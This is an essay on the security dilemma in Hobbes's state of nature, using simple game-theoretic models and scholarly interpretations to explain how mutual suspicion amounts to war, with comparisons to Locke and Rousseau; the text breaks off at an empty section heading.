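# The security dilemma in Hobbes's state of nature: how mutual suspicion can amount to war without fighting

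## Hobbes's state of nature and two simple games

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make another side less safe, so both may end up worse off. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) gave an early and influential version of the reasoning behind this idea. He held that people who live without a government strong enough to restrain them all are at war even when nobody is fighting, because each has reason to fear the others and to strike first. Writers on strategy took up the same reasoning during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to consider the possibility of a surprise nuclear attack by the other. The reasoning has since entered the debate about governments and companies competing to build advanced AI.

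### Hobbes, the Civil War and Thucydides

Hobbes was a vicar's son from near Malmesbury, and from 1608 he worked as tutor and secretary to the Cavendishes, one of England's most powerful families. He lived through the long quarrel between King Charles I and Parliament over which of them had the final say. In 1626 Parliament refused the king money for his wars, so he raised it through a forced loan. The quarrel became open war in 1642, and in 1649 the victors beheaded the king. Hobbes followed these events from Paris, where he had gone in 1640 and later taught the king's exiled son. Oakeshott (2000), in *Introduction to Leviathan*, quotes Hobbes as saying that he was moved to write by "grief for the present calamities of my country". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, Hobbes traced civil war above all to disagreement over who holds the ultimate political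 authority.

Hobbes's remedy for the state of nature, set out most fully in *Leviathan* (1651), was a ruler or assembly with absolute power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that later philosophers have mostly used that conclusion as something to argue against. But strategists borrowed his account of the problem, which could be right even if his remedy was wrong.

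Hobbes had met the same trouble between states long before the Civil War. In 1629 he published the first book under his own name, an English translation of Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BC). Each city publicly accused the other of wrongs, but Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, thought the real cause was seldom mentioned. It was the growth of Athenian power, which in Hobbes's English "putting the Lacedaemonians [Spartans] into fear necessitated the war". Thucydides also has Athenian envoys say that their city extended its rule "chiefly for fear, next for honour, and lastly for profit". The British scholar of international relations Martin Wight, in *Gain, Fear and Glory*, compared these motives with the causes of war that Hobbes later listed. Wight added that this kind of fear is a reasoned expectation of future harm rather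 than panic. Hobbes's *De Cive* (1642) likewise defines fear as foresight of future evil, so someone who locks the door at night is afraid in that sense even if they don't feel frightened.

### A condition without a common power

Hobbes's state of nature is the condition of people who live with no common power able to keep them all in awe. He describes it mainly in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. He thought people had lived this way in some places, but never across the whole world at once. His examples were certain peoples of America, who he supposed had no government beyond the family, kings in their dealings with one another, and countries that had fallen from peaceful government into civil war, which was the case his readers knew best.

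Critics have objected that nobody lives as a lone individual, since children grow up in families and people have friends, clans and churches. This is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Hobbes's behalf that small groups may fall into the same conflicts as individuals. If so, the argument requires only parties of some kind with no authority above them.

Hobbes's argument starts from equality. He knew that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he thought the differences were too small to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. So even the strongest person cannot safely ignore his weakest neighbour. Equality of ability also leads to equality of hope. If two people want the same field and cannot share it, each has a fair prospect of getting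 it, and neither has an obvious reason to give way.

Hobbes added to equality what he called the right of nature. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he defined it as each person's liberty, not duty, to use his own power as he sees fit to preserve his own life. Because almost anything might help a person survive among enemies, the right in practice extends to everything, "even to one another's body". Each person also decides for himself what his safety requires. Hobbes argued in *The Elements of Law* (1640) that if someone else may judge whether I am in danger, then by the same reasoning I may judge whether his verdict is good for me, so the decision comes back to me. Without a court, then, nobody has the standing to tell a frightened neighbour that his fear is excessive.

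Chapter 13 names three causes of quarrel among people in this condition. Competition makes them attack for gain, whether land, cattle, or mastery over other people. Diffidence, which for Hobbes meant distrust of others rather than shyness, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over things as slight as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of lecture notes, gives a sensible reason for this: where there are no police, a reputation for hitting back attracts allies, so a person who lets an insult go unanswered can lose real protection.

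Hobbes had arranged this material differently in earlier works. In *The Elements of Law* he began with glory, arguing that because some people are vain and want to be above the rest, those who ask only for equality are exposed to attack, and general distrust follows. In *De Cive* he derived mutual fear from equality and a will to hurt. Everyone has this will, but in a temperate man it comes only from the need to defend himself against those who are not temperate.

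Unlike a man who attacks for gain or glory, a man who attacks from diffidence wants nothing from his victim except to be left alone, and he attacks only because he cannot count on that. Hobbes called his remedy anticipation, which means mastering others by force or wiles before they can master him. Whether anticipation makes sense depends on what each party gains and loses by it, and a little game theory makes the question precise.

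### Waiting and striking as a game

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which two or more parties each choose what to do, and each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that represents how good a result is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a party better than any alternative, whatever the others do. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of choices from which no party could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the parties.

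Suppose two neighbours, A and B, live where there is no law. Each must decide tonight whether to wait or to strike, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

The most famous game of this shape is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which two prisoners in separate cells each do better by informing on the other. With neighbours in place of prisoners it looks like this:

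| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 2 by striking too and 1 by waiting. Striking is better by one point either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both strike and get 2 each. They would get 3 each if both waited, but mutual waiting is not an equilibrium because either could gain by striking instead.

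A's decision to strike does not depend on fear, because A would strike even if certain that B would wait. Reassurance is therefore useless, and the only way out is to change the payoffs. A government does this by punishing whoever attacks. If the punishment takes two points off the payoff for striking, A gets 2 instead of 4 for attacking a peaceful neighbour and 0 instead of 2 for fighting an aggressive one, so waiting becomes the dominant strategy.

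The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the two highest payoffs have changed places. Each neighbour now likes peace better than a successful attack:

| Assurance game | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting (4) than by striking (3). If B strikes, A does better by striking (2) than by waiting (1). Neither choice is dominant. There are now two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both strike, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has only the bad one. Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* draws the same contrast. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) observes that in an assurance game, self-interest gives a player reasons both to cooperate and not to, because cooperating may bring either the best result or the worst.

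What A should do then depends on what A expects. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will strike. Waiting brings 4 if B waits and 1 if B strikes, so on average it is worth

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Striking brings 3 if B waits and 2 if B strikes, which averages

3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*.

Striking is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* is greater than one half. At a 40% chance of attack, waiting is worth 2.8 and striking 2.6, so A waits. At 60%, waiting is worth 2.2 and striking 2.4, so A strikes, even though A would still much rather have peace and bears B no ill will.

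The threshold is one half because A loses the same amount from either possible mistake. A loses one point by striking a neighbour who would have waited (3 instead of 4), and one point by waiting when the neighbour strikes (1 instead of 2). Different payoffs would change the threshold. If waiting while B strikes were worth −1 instead of 1, say because surprise is deadlier, A would lose three points by that mistake and should strike whenever the chance of B striking is above one quarter. Calculating a threshold requires payoffs that measure how much better one result is than another, though a ranking of the results is enough to find the equilibria.

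Scholars have not settled which of the games Hobbes had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the prisoner's dilemma as one reading among several; on others, the trouble lies in shortsightedness or in the passions of proud or spiteful people. The lecture notes from Pomona College use the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate diffidence, which seems to be a mistake. In their story, two people who don't want to fight come to blows because each suspects the other's suspicions. But their table ranks attacking a peaceful neighbour above peace, and people with those preferences hardly need suspicion to make them attack.

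Hobbes's rules for leaving the state of nature fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. In chapter 14 he says that a person ought to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and should give up the right to all things "when others are so too", meaning when they are willing to do the same. If they are not, he has no reason to disarm alone and make himself their prey. This advice suits someone who does best by waiting if others wait and striking if they strike. But Hobbes also believed that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and the prisoner's dilemma describes their payoffs correctly. His state of nature probably contains both kinds of people. The assurance game is more relevant to those who want only to be left in peace, since it is the one in which fear can lead them to attack.

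### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

So far A has feared an attack tonight. Fear of a later attack can also lead to war, and writers on strategy distinguish the two cases.

A pre-emptive attack is one that a side makes because it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the other is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt on 5 June 1967, which destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, but historians still argue about whether it was going to attack.

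A preventive attack is one that a side makes because the other is growing stronger and would be more dangerous later. Sparta's decision to fight Athens is an example, if Thucydides was right about its cause. Athens's growing power was enough reason for the Spartans to fight, even if they did not believe that an Athenian army was on its way.

Suppose A is sure that B will wait tonight, but thinks there is a chance *q* that B will strike some years from now, when B has grown too strong for A to resist. Striking now is worth 3 for certain. Waiting is worth 4 if B stays peaceful and 1 if not, or 4 − 3*q* on average. If tonight is A's only opportunity, striking is the better choice once *q* exceeds one third, a lower threshold than the one half in the assurance game. This is true even if B has not formed any hostile plan.

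Hobbes knew that this reasoning could be used to justify an attack. In the early 1620s he did secretarial work for Francis Bacon, who cited this passage of Thucydides to argue that England must attack Spain to defend itself, according to Hoekstra and Iori (2022) in *Thomas Hobbes's Translation of 'The Plague of Athens'*. They read Hobbes's translation as an attempt to resist such uses of the book by drawing attention to Athens's disastrous later expedition against Sicily. Yet by 1640 Hobbes himself was arguing for prevention, at least where the other party is already at one's mercy. He wrote in *The Elements of Law* that anyone who wants to be safe contradicts himself if he lets a beaten enemy go free to "gather strength and be our enemy".

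## How suspicion leads people who want only safety to strike first

Hobbes argues for anticipation in only a few paragraphs of chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, and he leaves some steps for the reader to supply. Here is the argument as a list of premises, with short quotations from the Standard Ebooks edition.

1. People are roughly equal in strength and wit, so nobody is safe from anybody else.
2. Equal ability brings "equality of hope": each person has a fair prospect of getting what he wants.
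3. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies and try to "destroy or subdue one another".
4. Anyone who owns something worth taking must therefore expect others to come for it, and perhaps for his life or liberty too. Whoever takes it is then "in the like danger of another".
5. So everyone has reason to distrust everyone else.
6. Against this danger no protection is "so reasonable, as anticipation".
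7. Some people also enjoy conquest, and pursue it "farther than their security requires".
8. People who would be content "within modest bounds" could not survive among such neighbours for long by defence alone, so they too must increase their power by invasion.

If this is right, a person who wants only safety has good reason to attack neighbours who have done him no harm. Hobbes adds that others ought to allow this, since his survival depends on it.

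The two games of waiting and striking describe a single night, but anticipation in this argument is a continuing policy. A farmer who subdues the neighbour to his east still has a neighbour to his west, and he now owns more land worth taking. Hobbes advises him to keep subduing others until nobody is left who could endanger him.

### Testing the premises

Hobbes's evidence for equality of mind is partly a joke. He says that almost everyone thinks himself wiser than nearly everyone else, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than every man being content with his share. This supports the second premise, even though it doesn't show how wise people are, because hope depends on what people believe about their chances. People who overrate themselves will fight for things they are unlikely to win. On strength, the lecture notes from Pomona College reduce the premise to the claim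 that nobody is invincible, which is easy to accept. If one party were simply dominant, the others would have no hope of winning and there would be no fight.

The third premise needs more support because, according to the same notes, it assumes scarcity and a willingness to kill. Hobbes wrote only that people become enemies "if" they want the same thing, and where good land is plentiful, a latecomer can settle elsewhere. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, find stronger support in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes discusses competition for riches, honour and command. In that chapter, people want particular goods and also the power to go on living well. Power is relative, so one person's gain is a loss to his rivals, and plentiful land would not end that kind of competition.

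Competition gives people a reason to distrust one another. The Pomona College notes express doubt that diffidence could cause conflict by itself, because people with nothing to gain from fighting have little reason to fear one another. That is probably right about how distrust begins, but distrust can continue after there is nothing left to fight over. Two families who have fought over a well may still fear each other after it runs dry, because each remembers what the other was willing to do.

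The argument depends most on the sixth premise, which assumes, though Hobbes does not say so here, that surprise greatly improves an attacker's chances. If people behind a good wall usually beat their attackers, a frightened person should build a wall instead of attacking. The sixth premise is also in some tension with the first. If the weakest can always kill the strongest, no amount of conquest makes anyone safe, and the conquered may be the people most likely to murder their master in his sleep. Hobbes can answer that anticipation only has to be safer than the alternatives, and that a master can make his subjects fight for him.

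Whether striking first is safer is partly a question of fact. Many societies have existed without a state, and their members did not live in a war of all against all, as the Pomona College notes point out. The notes suggest that Hobbes must mean that peace in such societies is less stable. This reading is sensible, but it is weaker than the claim that attack is the best policy for everybody, which would imply that those societies could hardly have existed.

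### Lying low and joining forces

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka, who wrote on Hobbes in the 1980s, objected that attacking is dangerous. The attacker may lose, and he also shows everyone else that he is a threat, which gives them a reason to unite against him. A person who cares only about safety might do better to lie low while more aggressive people fight each other, or to join a group whose members promise to defend one another.

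For someone who wants only safety, striking first makes sense if it is safer than waiting, which has risks of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacking a neighbour carries a 20% chance of death. If the neighbour has a 10% chance of attacking this year, and a surprise attack kills its victim 60% of the time, then waiting carries a 6% chance of death, less than a third of the risk of attacking.

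However, the danger may return each year. At 6% a year, the total risk of waiting passes 20% in the fourth year and reaches about 46% after ten. A single attack that ended the danger for good would then be safer. But attacking one neighbour does not remove the danger from the others and may make them more hostile, so the attacker may have to run the 20% risk several times. Which policy is safer depends on how long the danger lasts and how many neighbours there are.

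A Hobbesian could reply that lying low doesn't work for anyone with something to lose. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, reads chapter 13 as ruling out the quiet life, because a person who withdraws to cultivate what he wants encourages others to come and take it, for gain or for glory. Hobbes gives the example of someone who plants, sows and builds, and whose invaders arrive "with forces united". Hiding may protect a person who owns nothing, but he has to give up farming, building and trade, and their absence is much of the misery that Hobbes attributed to the state of nature.

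Hobbes also doubted that defensive groups could keep people safe. In chapter 17 he argued that a small band gives little security, because a few extra men on the other side are enough to beat it, and that a large one without a single direction quarrels over what to do. But he weakened his case in chapter 15 by saying that nobody in a condition of war can hope to survive without confederates, and that a man who breaks faith with them cannot count on anyone to take him in. Someone known for attacking harmless neighbours would surely have trouble finding confederates too, a disadvantage that chapter 13 leaves out.

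Kavka's objection therefore shows that anticipation is not always the most reasonable course. It is still the most reasonable course for people who have something worth taking and face a lasting danger, in places where surprise decides fights.

### Which game Hobbes describes

Philosophers began to restate Hobbes's argument in terms of game theory in the 1960s, and they disagreed about the payoffs. David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. He compared it to international disarmament, where every country would gain if all disarmed but each would rather keep its own weapons. The sixth premise, in which Hobbes recommends anticipation to "any man" without exception, is evidence for this reading, which also explains why war is unavoidable. But the reading cannot explain why Hobbes wrote about people who would be glad to stay within modest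 bounds. It also gives distrust no role, since in a prisoner's dilemma a person attacks even a neighbour he trusts completely.

Kavka and another American philosopher, Jean Hampton, supposed that the neighbours meet many times. A person who attacks today may then suffer for it tomorrow, when his victim retaliates and others have heard what he did. This fits chapter 15, where Hobbes warns the faithless man that nobody will have him as an ally. But repeated meetings give no reason for restraint if everyone knows which one will be the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that meeting, so holding back in the one before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

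If people keep meeting with no known end, peace can last without a sovereign, and it is hard to see why they would need one. Hampton answered that some people are too shortsighted to notice that they will meet again, so they attack as if they were meeting only once. Hobbes does say in chapter 18 that people lack the "prospective glasses" to see distant miseries. But in chapter 13 he calls anticipation reasonable, which fits poorly with explaining it as a failure of foresight. Schaefer and Sohn add that a model of endless repetition allows so many equilibria, peaceful and violent, that it predicts neither war nor peace.

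Hoekstra doubts that repeated meetings would do much to build trust. People can learn to trust each other by starting with small risks and returning good for good and harm for harm. But in Hobbes's state of nature, the first meeting may already be a matter of killing or being killed, and if one person kills the other, they can't meet again.

Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, started from two of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law tells people to give up their right to all things if others will do so too, and the third tells them to keep the agreements they make. Moehler inferred from Hobbes's separation of these laws that there are two problems. People in the state of nature lack assurance that others will disarm along with them, and they are tempted to cheat only once they have founded a society. This reading gives distrust the central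 place that Hobbes gave it.

Moehler's reading faces two difficulties. The first is that people who enjoy conquest do not fit an assurance game, and Moehler moves them into what he calls an "extended" state of nature, a distinction that Schaefer and Sohn think is a forced reading of the text. The second is that mutual waiting is an equilibrium of the assurance game, so war might never come. Schaefer and Sohn also argue that neighbours in such a game could reach peace by talking or by letting one of them move first.

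Talking may reassure neighbours less than they suppose. In the assurance game set out earlier, a person who has decided to strike gets 3 if his neighbour waits and only 2 if the neighbour also strikes. He therefore wants his neighbour to believe he is peaceful, just as a person who plans to wait does. Both an honest neighbour and a treacherous one would say, "I'll wait if you will."

The state of nature may contain several games rather than one, as Eggers argues in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*. Two people content with what they have are in an assurance game, and two people who enjoy conquest are in a prisoner's dilemma. When a contented person meets a conqueror, their payoffs differ. The contented one does best to strike if he knows whom he is facing, but he usually doesn't know.

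### How few conquerors it takes

Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, argues that Hobbes thought uncertainty about other people was a more important cause of conflict than selfishness. In Chung's model, people are either moderates, who like mutual peace best, or dominators, who would rather attack a peaceful neighbour. Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

A simple calculation gives the idea. Let *d* be the share of dominators, and suppose for the moment that all the moderates wait. A moderate who attacks a peaceful neighbour loses 1 point compared with peace. If he waits and the other strikes, he loses *L* points compared with striking too. Striking is the better choice for him when

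*dL* > 1 − *d*, which means *d* > 1/(1 + *L*).

If *L* is 1, the threshold is one-half, as in the assurance game set out earlier. It falls to one dominator in ten if *L* is 9, and to one in a hundred if *L* is 99. Above the threshold, moderates strike even one another, though all of them would prefer peace.

Chung found that war is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people value their lives highly enough. Schaefer and Sohn object that the second result requires people to put an almost unlimited value on life, whereas Hobbes wrote that pain can lead people to count death as a good. Kavka's point also applies here, since people who value their lives highly have reason to strike only where striking is safer than waiting, and have reason to stay at home where it is more dangerous.

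Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, dropped the assumption that people reason their way to an equilibrium. In his computer simulation, players with varied preferences started out knowing nothing about one another and adjusted their behaviour according to what had worked best in past encounters. Even a tiny proportion of dominators pushed the population towards general war, because moderates who had met them learned to strike first. Without any dominators, peace held. This explains how a few violent people could spoil life for everyone, but it requires victims to survive long enough to learn from experience. It also makes dominators essential to the argument, and Schaefer and Sohn argue that Hobbes did not. In chapter 13 he first recommends anticipation and only then mentions the lovers of conquest, beginning "Also because there be some". On this reading, the first six premises are a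 complete argument and the last two make the conflict worse.

Schaefer and Sohn built a model to show that war could break out even if no one enjoys conquest. Two people each receive $2 if both wait and $1 if both strike. If only one strikes, he gets $3 and his victim gets nothing. Everyone in their main example likes money but dislikes having either more or less than the other. A number *a*, which Schaefer and Sohn call modesty, measures the strength of that dislike. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worth 3 − 3*a*, against 2 for keeping the peace, so anyone with *a* below one third attacks whatever he expects the other to do. He takes no pleasure in mastering others, but he wants the extra dollar more than he minds the inequality.

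Everyone else waits only if the chance that the other person will wait is at least

1/2 + 1/(6*a*).

Suppose modesty, *a*, is spread evenly through the population from 0.2 to 1, and people know this but cannot see one another's modesty. One sixth of them are below one third and will strike whatever others do, so at most 83% will wait. People with *a* below 0.5 need a better chance than that of meeting someone who will wait, so they strike too, which leaves at most 62.5% waiting. Even the most modest person, with *a* equal to 1, needs a 67% chance, so everybody strikes. Each person can work this out without ever meeting an attacker.

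The result depends on how modesty is distributed. If it runs evenly from 0.2 to 2 instead, about 7% of people attack regardless of what others do, and the same chain of reasoning can stop while five in six people are still waiting. Schaefer and Sohn accept that their conclusion requires a population that is not too altruistic, and that the model needs some people who attack whatever others do, even if they do so for gain rather than pleasure.

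Hobbes's argument requires few people who love conquest, and perhaps none. War is possible even among moderate people if they expect each other to attack, because mutual attack is always an equilibrium in an assurance game. To show that war is inevitable, Hobbes must assume that some people would attack a neighbour they knew to be peaceful, and that either surprise attacks are deadly enough or everyone else is grasping enough for those few to matter.

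### Whether disagreement matters more than fear

Abizadeh (2011) argues in *Hobbes on the Causes of War* that this debate has the wrong emphasis, because the primary source of war in Hobbes is disagreement. On this reading, people are touchy about their standing and take contradiction as a sign of contempt. Such slights make them disproportionately angry, and preachers and politicians can exploit that anger. If so, a government keeps the peace largely by settling the meaning of disputed words and limiting public quarrels over doctrine, as well as by punishing attackers.

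Hobbes lists "a different opinion" among the trifles that people fight over, and in *De Cive* he said that the fiercest wars are those between sects of one religion or factions of one state. He wrote that book shortly before the Civil War, when England was already arguing over religion and the limits of royal power. Abizadeh (2020) argues in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War* that by 1651 Hobbes had dropped his earlier argument from the vanity of some people, but still held that people who want respect see contempt in disagreement.

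An explanation based on feeling slighted fits Hobbes's text on glory better than his argument for anticipation. In chapter 13 of Leviathan, he recommends anticipation before he mentions insults, and the reason he gives is self-preservation. His appeal to the reader's own experience also concerns danger rather than insult. A traveller takes a weapon, and a householder locks his doors at night and his chests even against his own servants.

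Two neighbours who agree about God, politics and each other's merits could still fear one another if both depended on the same well in a dry year. If they instead despised each other's opinions but could do each other no harm, they would quarrel without being at war. Fear therefore seems more central to the argument for anticipation, though disagreement may explain more of the civil war that Hobbes lived through. Disagreement can also add to fear. When a man publicly calls his neighbour a heretic or a traitor, the neighbour has reason to wonder what he might do next.

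## Why a standing readiness to fight counts as war

Hobbes held that people without a common power are at war, even though most of them are not fighting on most days. He could say this because he defined war as "a tract of time" in which "the will to contend by battle is sufficiently known" (chapter 13, Standard Ebooks text). On this definition, war lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary", and all other time is peace.

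The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, a contemporary of Hobbes, defined war as a condition rather than an activity before Hobbes did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of War* sets Hobbes's definition beside Grotius's, which calls war the state of the contending parties, and that of the Roman statesman Cicero, who called it "a contention by force". Grotius's definition covers only parties who are already contending, while Hobbes's also covers those who are willing to.

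### The will, the knowledge, the time and the assurance

A person can have a will to fight without wanting to fight. Hobbes also calls this will a disposition, and a disposition can exist without ever showing itself, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A farmer who would gladly leave his neighbour alone, but would attack him if frightened enough, has this disposition. So do both neighbours in the assurance game. This part of the definition covers almost everybody, so the other parts have to narrow it.

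Others must also know of the will to fight. If a man secretly plans to murder his neighbour, the neighbour is in danger but goes on planting and sleeping as before, and the two are not yet at war in Hobbes's sense. *De Cive* had required more than knowledge, since the will had to be "fully declar'd either by Words, or Deeds", though a small deed could be enough. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes counted refusing one man the trade allowed to others as a declaration of hatred, and so of war. *Leviathan* seems to drop the need for any declaration. People know from their general situation how others are likely to act, so a farmer can be at war with a stranger over the hill who has never spoken to him.

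The French philosopher Yves Charles Zarka, in *On War* (2017), argues that people in Hobbes's state of nature respond to signs as well as to force, and that even a killing is a sign. A killing removes one enemy, and everyone who hears of it learns what the killer is prepared to do.

Hobbes's point that a war includes periods without fighting is easier to accept. We don't usually think a war stops each evening when the armies make camp. Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939, and the armies on the Western Front did little fighting for about eight months. Historians still date the war from September. If quiet months belong to a war because both sides remain ready to fight, Hobbes can ask why the same readiness should not count as war before the first battle.

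That leaves assurance, which means good reason to believe that the other side will not attack. Hobbes's own example of locked doors raises a problem because, as he points out, people lock up even where there are laws and armed officers. If a locked door is a sign of missing assurance, the citizens of a well-run country are at war too. Hobbes must therefore have meant that assurance can be good enough without being complete. Someone who locks the door at night can still sleep soundly and go to work in the morning. Hobbes doesn't say how much assurance is enough, but a sensible test is whether fear stops people from doing what they would otherwise do.

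### The comparison with bad weather

Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which he said consists in an inclination to rain over many days, not in "a shower or two of rain." A month without fighting is not peace if people remain ready to fight, just as a dry afternoon in a wet week does not make the weather good. Nor does one murder put a well-governed town at war, any more than one shower spoils a fine June.

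Hobbes's comparison of war to foul weather also explains how expecting an event can do damage even if the event never happens. Grass needs several dry days after cutting to become hay, so a farmer who expects rain leaves it standing and loses the hay even if the rain holds off.

But a period without attacks is also evidence about the danger, and Hobbes did not consider how long it would have to last to show that the danger had passed. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% each year. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then about 35%, so a quiet decade proves little. The chance of thirty quiet years is only about 4%, so people who have gone that long without an attack have good reason to think the danger is lower than 10% a year, whether or not they have a government. Hobbes could reply that the quiet lasted only because everyone stayed armed. That is sometimes true, but if he always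 gives this reply, no amount of peaceful experience could count as evidence against his view.

In one respect, the comparison with bad weather makes war look less dangerous than it is. People who sharpen their swords because they expect an attack may well make one more likely, whereas farmers who put on their coats have no effect on the rain.

### How fear leaves a field bare

Suppose that planting a field costs a farmer 40 in seed and labour, and that the harvest is worth 100. Let *s* be the chance, in his estimation, that someone will seize it. Planting is then worth, on average,

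100(1 − *s*) − 40 = 60 − 100*s*.

He gains by planting only if *s* is below 60%. At 50% he would gain 10 on average, so he plants, but at 70% he would lose 10 on average, so he leaves the field bare. Even if nobody was going to come, he is then 60 poorer than he would have been in safety, although no crime has occurred.

In terms of wealth, leaving a field bare out of fear is worse than theft, which only moves the grain to someone else. If the farmer plants and a raider carries off the harvest without hurting anyone, the farmer has lost 40 and the raider has gained 100, so together they are 60 better off than if the field had stayed bare.

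The farmer might pay for protection instead. If a watchman costs 30 and cuts the danger from 70% to 10%, the expected gain from planting is 90 − 40 − 30 = 20. A traveller would see a peaceful farm, but the farmer's expected gain is a third of what it would be in safety, and the watchman is keeping watch when he could be growing something.

Danger discourages slow investments most. If a farmer has a 10% chance each year of losing what he has planted, grain that costs 40 to grow and yields 100 within the year is worth 90 − 40 = 50 to him. An orchard that costs the same but takes ten years to yield fruit worth 100 is worth only 35 − 40 = −5, because the chance that he would still hold it by then is about 35%. He therefore sows grain every year instead of planting the orchard.

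Hobbes's list of what is missing in a time of war fits this pattern. He says there is no place for industry "because the fruit thereof is uncertain", then lists farming, navigation, imported goods, comfortable buildings, machines for moving heavy things, geography, timekeeping, arts and letters. Most of these take a lot of work at the start and bring benefits later. Even geometry, which a raider can't steal, takes years of leisure to learn, and somebody else has to grow the learner's food in the meantime.

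Hobbes's list is too sweeping, though. By the same arithmetic, people would still grow grain at a danger of 10% a year, and barely at 50%. Farming would stop entirely only if the danger were very high or the farmers were too poor to risk their seed. Hobbes called "continual fear and danger of violent death" worst of all, and that fear is a harm in itself, even to someone whose barn is full.

### Locke's declared design

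The English philosopher John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, thought war required more than a standing readiness to fight. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), a state of war begins when someone declares, by word or action, a "sedate settled design" on another man's life. A threat made in a moment of anger is not enough. Locke complained that "some men" had confused the state of nature with the state of war, which he considered as far apart as peace and mutual destruction.

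Locke distinguishes the state of nature, in which people have no common judge but may live peacefully, from the state of war, in which someone uses force without right, whether or not there is a judge. A highway robber is therefore at war with his victim even in a well-governed country, because the law can't arrive in time to save the victim's life. Hobbes wouldn't count a single robbery as war, because he defines war as a lasting readiness to fight. He would say that two armed farmers with no government are at war even if they have never threatened each other, whereas Locke would say they are at peace.

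The disagreement between Hobbes and Locke matters when one farmer attacks another out of fear. Hobbes would say that the two were already at war and that the attacker did only what his safety required. Locke would say that the attacker started the war and that his victim may kill him as he might kill a wolf. Most people would side with Locke about the blame. But Locke's definition of war doesn't cover the farmer who leaves his field bare, because he fears people who have declared nothing, and a raider has every reason to keep quiet until the grain is ripe.

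Locke is also closer to Hobbes than his complaint suggests. He lets a man kill a thief who wants only his purse, because someone who would take away his liberty might take everything else too. The victim infers what the thief might do from the power he has, much as Hobbes's frightened man does, but Locke makes him wait until the thief has acted. Locke also says that where nobody has authority to settle disputes, "every the least difference is apt to end" in war, and that avoiding this is one great reason for having governments. If so, people without a judge have rather little assurance even while they are at peace.

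### Rousseau's war between states

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted that war is a lasting condition, but used the point against Hobbes. In *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that people in their original independence may fight when they meet, but have too little lasting contact to be either at peace or at war. Nikolakakis (2024), in *Realist or utopian pacifist?*, quotes a fuller definition, in which war results from two states' "mutual, stable and declared disposition" to destroy or weaken each other. War therefore begins with sovereign states, as *The Paradox of "Just War" in Rousseau's Theory of Interstate Relations* (2015) observes, whereas in Hobbes it comes before them.

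Rousseau thought there could be war without fighting. Galice (2018), in *L'état de guerre selon Rousseau et le système national / mondial hiérarchisé*, quotes a passage in which Rousseau distinguishes making war, which involves continual hostilities, from a state of war, in which declared enemies leave each other alone but remain enemies. He thought long wars usually reach this state when people tire of them but cannot finish them. One of his modern editors compared the condition to the Cold War.

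Rousseau had a humane reason for insisting that only states can be at war. If only states are enemies, a soldier who lays down his arms becomes an ordinary man again and nobody may kill him. This defeats the usual defence of enslaving prisoners, that the conqueror spared their lives in exchange for their freedom. The argument is a good one for protecting prisoners and civilians, but a poor one for denying that two families can be at war, since a feud may be mutual, open and generations old. Rousseau dismissed the private wars of medieval lords as abuses of feudalism, but an abuse can still be a war. His rule is also hard to reconcile with his claim in the same chapter that the state of war continues between a victor and the captive he has enslaved.

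Rousseau's objection to Hobbes works best against a claim about the earliest human beings, whom Rousseau imagined as solitary and without lasting property. The people in Hobbes's state of nature plant, sow and build, and their neighbours know where to find them. According to Nikolakakis, Rousseau regarded Hobbes's state of nature as already a kind of society. Neighbours in such a society have lasting relations, so they can be lasting enemies.

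### Whether the concept is too wide

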